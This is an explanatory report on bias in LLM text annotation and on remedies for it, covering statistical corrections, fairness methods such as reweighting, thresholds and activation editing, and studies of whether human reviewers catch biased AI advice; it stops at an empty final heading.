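Researchers who interview people have to turn the answers into data. They usually write a codebook, which defines each theme they are looking for, and trained coders mark where each theme appears. Researchers code social media posts and written records in the same way. The work is slow, so many now put the codebook in a prompt and have an LLM label every text. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on this practice. It found that 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and that 48 of those 85 disregarded the need to validate the model. Papers that covered validation mostly relied on simple performance measures. But a model with high average accuracy can still bias a study that compares groups if its errors are uneven across them.

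### A gap made of errors

Take a theme, such as distrust of doctors, that is present in 40% of interviews in each of two groups. An LLM detects it 90% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, perhaps because people in the second group express it less directly. In both groups, it also marks the theme in 10% of the interviews that lack it. If p is the true share of interviews with the theme, and TPR and FPR are the model's true and false positive rates, then

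reported share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

This gives 0.36 + 0.06 = 42% for the first group and 0.28 + 0.06 = 34% for the second. The study reports an 8-point gap where none exists, although the model labelled 86% of the interviews correctly.

Collecting more interviews makes the mistake more convincing. With 100 interviews in each group, the z-test for a difference between two rates gives a z-score of about 1.2, a result that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the score is 3.7. Uneven errors can also hide a real difference. If the theme were present in 53% of the second group's interviews, the model would report 42% for both groups.

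Errors that affect both groups equally do less damage. Suppose that in both groups the model detected the theme 80% of the time when it was present and wrongly reported it 10% of the time when it was absent. True shares of 40% and 30% would come out as 38% and 31%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 7, but the errors would not create a gap where none existed.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can bias a result by any amount if its errors are related to the variables under study. The bias is limited in a simple comparison of shares. If 5% of all labels across two groups of equal size are wrong, the errors can create a gap of at most 10 percentage points, but many real differences in social science are smaller than that.

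Labels often feed a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with people's characteristics. Let Y be the correct label, Ŷ the model's label and X a characteristic, such as 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. In a linear regression on X alone,

slope from Ŷ = slope from Y + Cov(X, Ŷ − Y) / Var(X).

The last term is the slope from regressing the model's errors on X. In the example, the model overstates the theme by 2 points in the first group and understates it by 6 in the second, so the term is 8 points. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

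A model can mislabel some groups' text more often than others' for ordinary reasons. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) mentions models that do worse on some linguistic styles. Text length may also matter. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), the transcripts that LLMs coded correctly were on average 41 to 92 tokens shorter than those they got wrong, though for one theme the pattern reversed under some prompts. Where greater length causes mistakes, a group that gives longer answers will get less accurate labels.

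### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

The best-known test on real interviews is in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023). It used 2,407 open-ended interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer. The test covered 19 codes, such as religious aspirations, low educational ambitions and reliance on God.

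The researchers gave the same task, in English translation, to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, all now long outdated. In each prompt, they defined one code, gave four worked examples and asked for an interpretation before the label. For comparison, they trained a small conventional model for each code on the sociologists' labels. The small models were right 96.9% of the time, ChatGPT 90.9% and the Llama models about 85%.

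Most codes were rare, so a model that never applied them would still have scored well on accuracy. The LLMs instead applied most codes too often, and overused some more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

The researchers tested for uneven errors by regressing each model's errors on the interviewees' characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education and income, and checking whether these together explained more of the errors than chance would. For the 12 codes about aspirations and ambitions, the test was significant at the 5% level for six codes with ChatGPT, five with one Llama model, four with the other, and one with the small models. Across all 19 codes, the test was significant for only one code with the small models.

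Uneven labels can change a study's findings, as they did for low educational ambitions. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low ambitions significantly more often than hosts, and the child's sex made no clear difference. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT's labels would have missed the real difference between refugees and hosts and reported a false, though significant, difference between boys and girls.

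The comparison may make the small models look better than they are. The tests for uneven errors used 667 interviews, but the researchers held out only 200 from training, so the small models had probably learned from many of the 667. The small models' errors were also uneven, differing between refugees and hosts by 1.2 percentage points for low educational ambitions, compared with 1.6 for ChatGPT.

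Ashwin and colleagues published the study in a sociology journal in 2025 and added Llama 3 to its keywords. The main finding was the same, but they now say that training a small model "may be" preferable, whereas in the preprint they said it probably was.

### Do newer models solve the problem?

Current LLMs are much better coders on average. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers also coded the same texts themselves from the same instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the seven studies where people agreed most, agreement averaged 0.61 between people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each LLM, excluding the oldest model. In the other seven, it averaged 0.28 between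 people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and LLMs.

These results suggest that LLMs are about as good as untrained but careful human coders. They don't show whether the errors are spread evenly across speakers, because Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement over all the texts in a study and did not break it down by who was speaking.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether using LLMs to label data changes the conclusions that studies draw. They had 18 LLMs, up to GPT-4o, label texts for 37 tasks, then ran 2,361 comparisons between two sets of texts, once with human labels and once with each model's. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and small models in about half. Conclusions chosen at random would be wrong 62.5% of the time, by the researchers' formula. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. Prompt wording accounted for less than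 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain.

The 31% needs some care because a conclusion counted as wrong whenever the model's labels moved a result across the threshold for statistical significance. A change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 was therefore an error, and the risk approached 70% for results near the threshold. Also, about half of the comparisons grouped texts by keyword, such as whether a tweet mentioned Trump, rather than by information in the original records, such as the author's sex.

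*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) breaks errors down by social group, but the groups consist of the people judging the texts. On two of its three datasets, an LLM's labels disagreed about equally often with judges from every group. On the third, they disagreed with Black judges 38% of the time and with judges from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. None of these tests repeats the refugee study's comparison using current models, so the size of the problem in those models remains unknown.

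An overall check can miss uneven labeling. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, found a similar problem when they used LLMs to fill in missing answers from a survey of Floridians about Hurricane Milton. Their preferred method had an average error close to zero, but this was because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The LLMs' answers were systematically too low for people with several disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability.

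### Correcting a share with hand labels

A researcher can repair the result without repairing the model. The method is to hand-label a random subset, measure the model's average error there, and subtract that error from the result for the full dataset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the corrected mean as

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ].

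The first term is the average of the model's labels f over N texts that nobody has checked. The second is the average difference between the model's labels and the hand labels Y over the n texts that have both. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²₍f−Y₎/n + σ²₍f₎/N),

where σ²₍f−Y₎ is the variance of the model's errors and σ²₍f₎ the variance of its labels.

Each of the two groups has 2,000 unchecked interviews and 200 hand-labelled ones. Among the first group's 200 hand-labelled interviews, coders should find the theme in about 80 and the model in 84, so the model's rate is 2 percentage points too high. Among the second group's 200, coders should again find it in about 80 but the model in only 68, so its rate is 6 points too low.

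| | First group | Second group | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 42% | 34% | 8 ± 3.0 points |
| Corrected labels | 42 − 2 = 40% | 34 + 6 = 40% | 0 ± 7.9 points |
| Hand labels alone | 40% | 40% | 0 ± 9.6 points |

A real sample would vary around these figures. The correction removes the false gap, but the margin grows from 3.0 points to 7.9, so the study would often miss a real gap of 5 points. Hand-labelling 800 interviews per group would bring the margin down to 4.7. The model's 4,000 labels add only about as much precision as another 100 hand labels in each group.

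The correction has to be made separately for each group. The model's average error across both groups is −2 points, and adding 2 points to each group's share gives 44% and 36%, which leaves the gap at 8 points.

If the model is poor enough, the corrected interval is wider than the one from hand labels alone. That would happen here if the model found only half of the cases and raised false alarms 20% of the time. *PPI++* (2023) gives the model's labels less weight when they are less reliable, so the interval is essentially never wider than if they were ignored.

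### Correcting a regression

Egami and colleagues developed a similar method, design-based supervised learning, with regressions in mind. It replaces each label with

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the correct label, based on the LLM's label and other information about the text. R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would send that text to an expert. For a text that no expert read, Ỹ is just g. If one text in ten goes to an expert, who finds a theme whose predicted probability, g, was 0.2, then Ỹ is 0.2 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.2. No single text can have a correct label of 8.2, but the large value also corrects for similar mistakes in the texts that nobody checked. Over many texts, the average of Ỹ approaches the average of the correct labels, even if g is badly wrong, and the researcher can use Ỹ in the regression as if it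 were the correct label.

In one of the paper's 18 datasets, an LLM detected misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Confidence intervals based on its labels alone contained the true share of misinformation 0.6% of the time, compared with 96.2% after the correction was applied with 100 expert labels. The typical error after correction was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. Where the LLM was 61% accurate, the correction still gave valid intervals but reduced the typical error by just 0.1 points compared with the expert labels alone.

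This method can use expert labels to correct the results of either an LLM or a small trained model, which weakens part of Ashwin and colleagues' case for small models. They argue that a researcher needs expert labels anyway to check an LLM, and might as well train a model on them. But a trained model can also make uneven errors, as theirs did for one code.

### What the correction needs

The texts that experts label must be a random sample, or at least one in which every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so researchers can't check only the interviews that look interesting. They can oversample a small group, and often should, since a simple random sample may include too few of its members. The sample must also come from the same collection as the rest of the texts, so labels from last year's interviews may not correct this year's.

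The sample of expert labels can't be too small either. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two corrections on regressions with four variables, using labels from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Both corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on one dataset it did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

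No correction can add a theme that the codebook lacks. Some researchers also use LLMs to propose the themes. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a Llama model generated about 3,000 codes on average from interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Grouping them into fewer than 100 made the list readable but more likely to contain invented, misrepresented or stereotypical themes.

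The hardest assumption to meet is that the hand labels are right. If the coders also detect the theme only 70% of the time in the second group, with the same rate of false alarms, the corrected share will be 34% and the false gap will return. Coders can make more errors on one group than another, as did the annotators who mistook African American English for abuse.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second layer of checking. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random subset of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In simulations, this cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the coders' labels were informative. The method still treats the expert's judgement as correct, so it would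 not remove a prejudice that the expert shares with the coders.

Some texts have no single right label. Nakamura and colleagues found that LLMs disagreed most about the texts that also divided people, and that clearer instructions for one task raised agreement between people from 0.27 to 0.64. For texts that remain ambiguous, they suggest calculating the result twice, first counting all of them as lacking a theme and then counting all of them as containing it. If 35% of interviews in each group clearly contain the theme and another 10% are ambiguous, each group's share lies between 35% and 45%, so the gap between the groups could be as large as 10 points in either direction.

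## Which corrections reduce bias, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the data, the training process, the finished model's internal workings or its outputs. Users can also change what they tell the model or ask it to do. Each approach has reduced bias in some tests, but most have drawbacks, such as lower accuracy or worse results for another group. Some corrections have increased the bias they were meant to remove.

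### Reweighting the data

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others. In a widely used version by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, an example from group s with label c gets the weight

w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c).

The numerator is the share of examples that would have both s and c if group and label were unrelated. The denominator is the actual share. In an example from *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), half of a company's employees are women and 60% of employees were promoted, but promoted women make up only 20% of all employees. If sex and promotion were unrelated, they would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, so each promoted woman gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The full calculation for 100 employees is as follows.

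| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted women | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Promoted men | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Other women | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Other men | 10 | 2 | 20 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each sex were promoted. Equalizing the rates makes sense if managers had unfairly passed over women, but the formula also removes real differences.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on 3,000 rounds of simulated data in which every label was correct. In one condition, a minority making up 20% of the population had a medical event at a rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. But about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases, 36.8% instead of 30.7%. That is 82 more missed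 cases per 10,000 members of the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

The minority lost most because reweighting moves each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate, which here was 10.7%, close to the majority's rate and far from the minority's. When the higher-risk group was the majority, its miss rate rose by only 2.0 points.

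Reweighting can help when a group's recorded rate of a condition is too low. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which clinics may screen for less often among minority mothers. Raising those mothers' predicted risk would then bring it closer to their true risk. A developer therefore has to know whether a recorded difference is real before deciding to remove it.

Better sampling avoids this problem but has its own drawbacks. *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that IBM released a "diverse" collection of faces that turned out to contain millions of photographs taken from the internet without consent.

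### Constraints and adversaries in training

A fairness constraint tells the computer to find the most accurate model whose error rates differ between groups by no more than some amount r:

|TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r and |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r.

In adversarial training, developers train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's internal numbers. They reward the first model for predicting the outcome and penalise it when the second model predicts the group correctly, so the first model learns to discard information about the group. Some of that information may be useful. A heart-disease model that discarded everything related to sex would also discard information about menopause, which affects women's risk.

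Alluhaibi found that researchers had tried adversarial training and other methods on diagnostic models, but their tests differed too much to rank the methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) made a controlled comparison of several other methods, training 11,000 models on census and medical-spending data with and without fairness methods. Like adversarial training, the method called learned fair representations is meant to remove information about the group. It could make error rates nearly equal, but it greatly reduced accuracy. Constraints did better, although models with one popular kind took about ten times as long to train as ordinary models.

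None of the methods Cruz and Hardt tested beat training the most accurate model possible and then setting a separate threshold for each group. Earlier studies had often found otherwise because they compared methods built on different underlying models, or required thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while letting other methods leave a gap. Cruz and Hardt tested only data in tables and one goal, equal error rates, so the result may not hold for images or text.

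### Separate thresholds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a way to correct a trained model by setting a different score threshold for each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 50, which accepts 80% of the borrowers who would repay in group A but only 60% of those in group B. Lowering B's threshold to 40 might raise its rate to 80% as well. The lender can do this without retraining the model. It needs only past scores, outcomes and group membership to choose the thresholds, and each new applicant's score and group to apply them.

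Equalising both error rates is harder. Suppose those thresholds also approve 20% of A's defaulters and 40% of B's, because the score separates good borrowers from bad ones less well in B. If no threshold for B can achieve A's figures, the lender has to make less accurate decisions about A. It could apply the score to a random two thirds of A's applicants, approve another 27% whatever their scores, and refuse the remaining 7%. It would then approve 80% of good borrowers and 40% of defaulters in both groups, but nobody in B would have gained. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in limiting accuracy to that of the group the score predicts worst, because the lender then has a financial reason to find better information about that group.

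The lender also has to use each applicant's group in the decision, which the law may forbid. American public employment offices once converted scores on an aptitude test to percentiles within each racial group. A committee of the National Academies recommended continuing to use score adjustments in job referrals. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

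That ban doesn't stop the medical team from using separate thresholds to screen papers. Its tool found 63 of the 70 relevant trials from rich countries and 18 of the 30 from poorer ones. If the team lowered the threshold for papers from poorer countries until the tool found 27 of the 30, it would find 90% of the relevant trials in each group. The team would have to read more irrelevant papers, but the tool would still find the same 63 trials from rich countries.

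### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object that many fairness methods achieve equality partly by making results worse for the group that was doing better. Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. If it catches 60% of cancers in Black patients and 80% in white patients, developers could raise the rate for Black patients to 80%, or they could move both rates to 70%, which means missing more cancers in white patients.

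Methods designed to preserve accuracy tend towards the second solution. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have some of these predictions. Raising the rate for Black patients all the way to 80% would require changing predictions made with higher confidence.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. Fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, which hides this loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite work by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision lowered the average rate of correct detection in every group.

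Their alternative is to set a minimum for each group instead of requiring equality, for example

TPR_g ≥ 0.8 for every group g.

This gives developers no reason to lower the rate of a group that already exceeds the minimum. It also causes more false alarms, and somebody has to pay for the extra scans.

A minimum rate is harder to apply when places are limited. A nursing programme with 100 places can't admit more Black patients without admitting fewer white ones, but the places one group loses go to the other. The objection is strongest against losses that help nobody, which a developer can find by reporting each group's results before and after a correction.

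### Further training and instructions for LLMs

Companies that use an LLM often can't retrain it, so the cheapest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of prompt with four kinds of further training on six small open models, and also tried the prompts on GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

The training methods included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another in each of many pairs. For instance, after a sentence about a physicist getting ready for work, the preferred answer described a young woman and the rejected one described an older white man. Another method trained a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracted the resulting changes from the original model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

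The table gives the average share of the six open models' answers that were judged unbiased, mainly by other AI models. BBQ's short questions, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is the productive one, again don't include the information needed to answer them. FairMT-Bench uses five-turn conversations.

| Correction | BBQ | FairMT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 72% |
| Prompt: warn about bias | 64% | 92% |
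| Prompt: check and revise the answer | 79% | 90% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 84% | 77% |
| Prompt: reason step by step to avoid bias | 85% | 96% |
| Training: unstereotyped answers only | 51% | 75% |
| Training: preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | 58% | 77% |
| Training: subtract biased changes | 71% | 74% |

Prompts generally did better than training. The fourth training method, which rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, lowered the BBQ score of all four models that could use it. DPO, however, barely affected the models' general abilities, and using it to train on gender alone reduced other biases about as well as training on every type. Subtracting biased changes lowered scores on a reasoning test by up to 34 percentage points.

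The BBQ scores exaggerate how well the prompts worked. The question offered only the two people as answers, and the score counted a guess against the stereotype as unbiased. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, close to the average without any correction, while one that always chose the wheelchair user would score 100%. A high score therefore shows that a model no longer follows the stereotype, but the model may still be guessing.

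*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompting strategy consistently stopped models from carrying their existing biases into new tasks. One strategy reduced bias by roughly a third or more in several models, but it cut one model's accuracy from 93% to 77%.

The rest of the prompt can also undo an instruction. The company details that Karvonen and Marks added to their hiring prompts raised the racial gap in Mistral Small's decisions from 2 to 11 percentage points, and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Even when an instruction changes what a model writes, as with the instructions to ignore prestige in paper searches, it may change the model's choices much less.

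### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. An LLM represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about White people, then took the difference between the two averages and rescaled it to get a direction u associated with race. They did the same for gender.

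Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit changes an activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the position of v along u. If the averages for the two groups are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 2.5, while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks made this change at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

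Before the edit, adding realistic details to the prompts produced gaps of up to 11 points in favour of Black applicants in four open models. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a résumé's only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The researchers found the directions using invented examples and tested them on real résumés, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the method to the test data.

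The edit cost some performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In early trials, setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The tests covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women, and they generally left out the detailed job descriptions a real employer would supply.

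Similar methods have done much worse elsewhere. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested two ways of removing a bias direction, a way of editing weights, and an instruction. They used ten models and a set of sentences called StereoSet. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, a model could prefer a stereotyped continuation, one that went against the stereotype, or an irrelevant one. The overall score was

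L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50,

where L is the percentage of cases in which the model preferred a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it preferred the stereotype to its opposite. A model with an L of 90 and an S of 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72.

Corrections significantly improved the score for the bias they targeted in only 20.6% of 160 experiments. In 31.5% of the checks on other kinds of bias, they made the score significantly worse. For instance, corrections aimed at race lowered the score for stereotypes about professions by an average of 3.2 points. Chand and colleagues think this happens because models learn overlapping representations of race, religion, gender and work, so changing one disturbs the others.

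Differences between the models may explain much of the contrast between Chand and colleagues' results and those of Karvonen and Marks. Chand and colleagues used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with Karvonen and Marks's 12 to 27 billion, and the smaller models tended to lose more coherence. Chand and colleagues also removed the bias direction completely, and only near the end of the model, while Karvonen and Marks moved activations to a midpoint throughout the model. Only three of Chand and colleagues' ten models had been trained to follow instructions, which may be why the instruction helped less than in *BiasFreeBench*.

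Editing activations can also help a model take account of a group's language. Models tend to continue text written in African American English as if it were in standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), prompting six models made them prefer a continuation in the same dialect 2 to 10 percentage points more often, while editing their activations made them prefer it 18 to 24 points more often.

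### Hiding identity and combining models

Removing names from a résumé is simple and needs no access to the model, but other details, such as alumni networks, can still reveal race. Similarly, hiding authors' names at a conference may not conceal their identities if a model recognises the paper. Removing more details makes identification harder, but may also remove evidence needed for a fair decision, such as a degree or a paper's references.

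Combining several models reduces bias only if they are biased in different directions. If three models favour the same group by 2, 4 and 6 points, their average still favours it by 4. LLMs are often biased in the same direction, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests and the citation experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, so combining them may do little to reduce bias.

### Overcorrection

A correction can also replace one bias with its opposite. Post-training may have done this in hiring, where most of the newer LLMs that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black applicants and women. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) offers more direct evidence from a different bias, the tendency of LLMs screening résumés to favour applicants who expressed trust in AI. The strongest prompt designed to prevent this reduced the bias overall but overcorrected in some settings.

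Some measures count overcorrection as success. *BiasFreeBench* gives a full score for guessing against a stereotype. When Chand and colleagues compared how often each method succeeded, they counted any fall in S as a success, even a fall below 50, where the model prefers the opposite of the stereotype.

Developers can reduce this risk by aiming for a neutral point and by recording the size of each gap and which group it favours. In a paired audit, the neutral point is clear, since equally qualified applicants should get the same answer. It is less clear for an image generator, because people disagree about whether its pictures of engineers should match the current workforce.

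### From benchmarks to real use

Improvements on a benchmark may not carry over to the task that matters. Asking models to rewrite the question first raised their average score by 29 points on BBQ's short questions but by only 5 points in the longer conversations. Xu and colleagues found that long prompts were harder to rewrite and that rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. The instructions that worked in simple hiring tests also failed when the prompts became more realistic.

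Karvonen and Marks showed that some improvements do carry over from invented examples to real résumés. Developers can find out whether a correction carries over only by testing it on the actual task, with the prompts and documents that people will use, and by repeating the test after release. Of the 87 publications in Alluhaibi's review of diagnostic AI, only seven described monitoring fairness once a system was in use.

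### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source of the bias | Most suitable remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | collect more, or oversample those available | privacy; repeated examples add no new information |
| Features that are less informative for one group | add better features | needs expert knowledge and new measurements |
| Labels that understate a group's need or ability | measure the outcome differently; reweight if that is impossible | needs evidence that the labels are wrong |
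| Unequal error rates from a single threshold | separate thresholds, with a minimum rate for each group | uses group membership; illegal in US employment tests |
| Learned associations in an open LLM | edit activations | some loss of ability; possible effects on other biases |
| Learned associations in a closed LLM | prompts tested on the real task | effects change with the wording and context |

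The evidence is strongest for changing what a model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital software. This change removed most of the measured disparity without separate rules for Black and white patients.

None of these remedies removes a real inequality that the data have recorded correctly. If poorer applicants lack a qualification because they have had less education, an employer could instead pay for their training or reconsider whether the job needs the qualification.

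## Do human reviewers and required audits catch the bias?

Since no correction removes all bias, organisations usually add a human reviewer who can overrule the model, an audit of its results, or both. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Such review removes bias only if people can recognise biased advice and resist it, and there is little experimental evidence that they can.

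### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States shortlist candidates for 16 jobs. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two résumés were from white men, two were from equally qualified men of one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was from a candidate who lacked the qualifications. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control how biased the recommendations were. The table gives their estimates for high-status jobs.

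| AI's advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the AI's advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Those who called the advice poor still followed it to some extent. When the advice favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates than with no advice.

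The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker one. The experiment shows that biased advice can sway people when candidates are closely matched, but not that they would accept a clearly worse candidate. The participants were also members of an online panel, not professional recruiters.

A reviewer is unlikely to notice bias from a single shortlist. A fair AI that recommended two of the four qualified men at random would pick both white men one time in six. Only a long run of such recommendations would look suspicious, and many reviewers never see enough of them to notice a pattern.

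Some participants took an Implicit Association Test on race and status before choosing candidates. This seemed to raise their selection of those who went against the stereotype, such as Black men for high-status jobs, by about 13%. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the direct comparisons was significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

### Professionals who overrode good and bad advice

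People with relevant experience resisted more, but not usefully. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and was paid according to how one of those chosen had actually performed. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

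Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

Without an AI, participants favoured women. The fair AI removed that gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI led participants to favour men and also shifted choices against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but those preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as with none. In later interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override an AI and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

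### Bias that outlasts the advice

Biased advice can also change the judgements people make on their own. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

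Another 50 people did the task with the network, always answering before they saw its answer. They answered "more sad" 50% of the time beforehand and 61% of the time in the last of six rounds. The rate did not rise among people who saw other people's answers instead. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the rate reached only 55%, so part of the effect came from believing that the answers were a machine's.

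The researchers then tested a social stereotype. They had Stable Diffusion draw financial managers, and 85% of its pictures showed white men. Asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change. Participants answered soon after seeing the pictures, so the test doesn't show how long the change lasts.

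Accurate algorithms can also improve people's own judgment. When people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the measured influence was equal.

An older study, Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it is switched off. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by checking whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for every sample with a 40/60 split. In the last of three experiments, people with the AI got 37% of these samples wrong, and still got 33% wrong after it was removed. Others practised without the AI first and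 got 7% wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% when they were given its help. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

In an earlier experiment in the series, errors fell further after the AI was switched off, from 35% to 18%, but people who had never used it got only 5% wrong. The samples had nothing to do with race or sex, but they were an easy test of human oversight because the evidence against the AI was on the screen, and a recruiter reading a rejected résumé rarely has evidence that clear.

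### Whether warnings help

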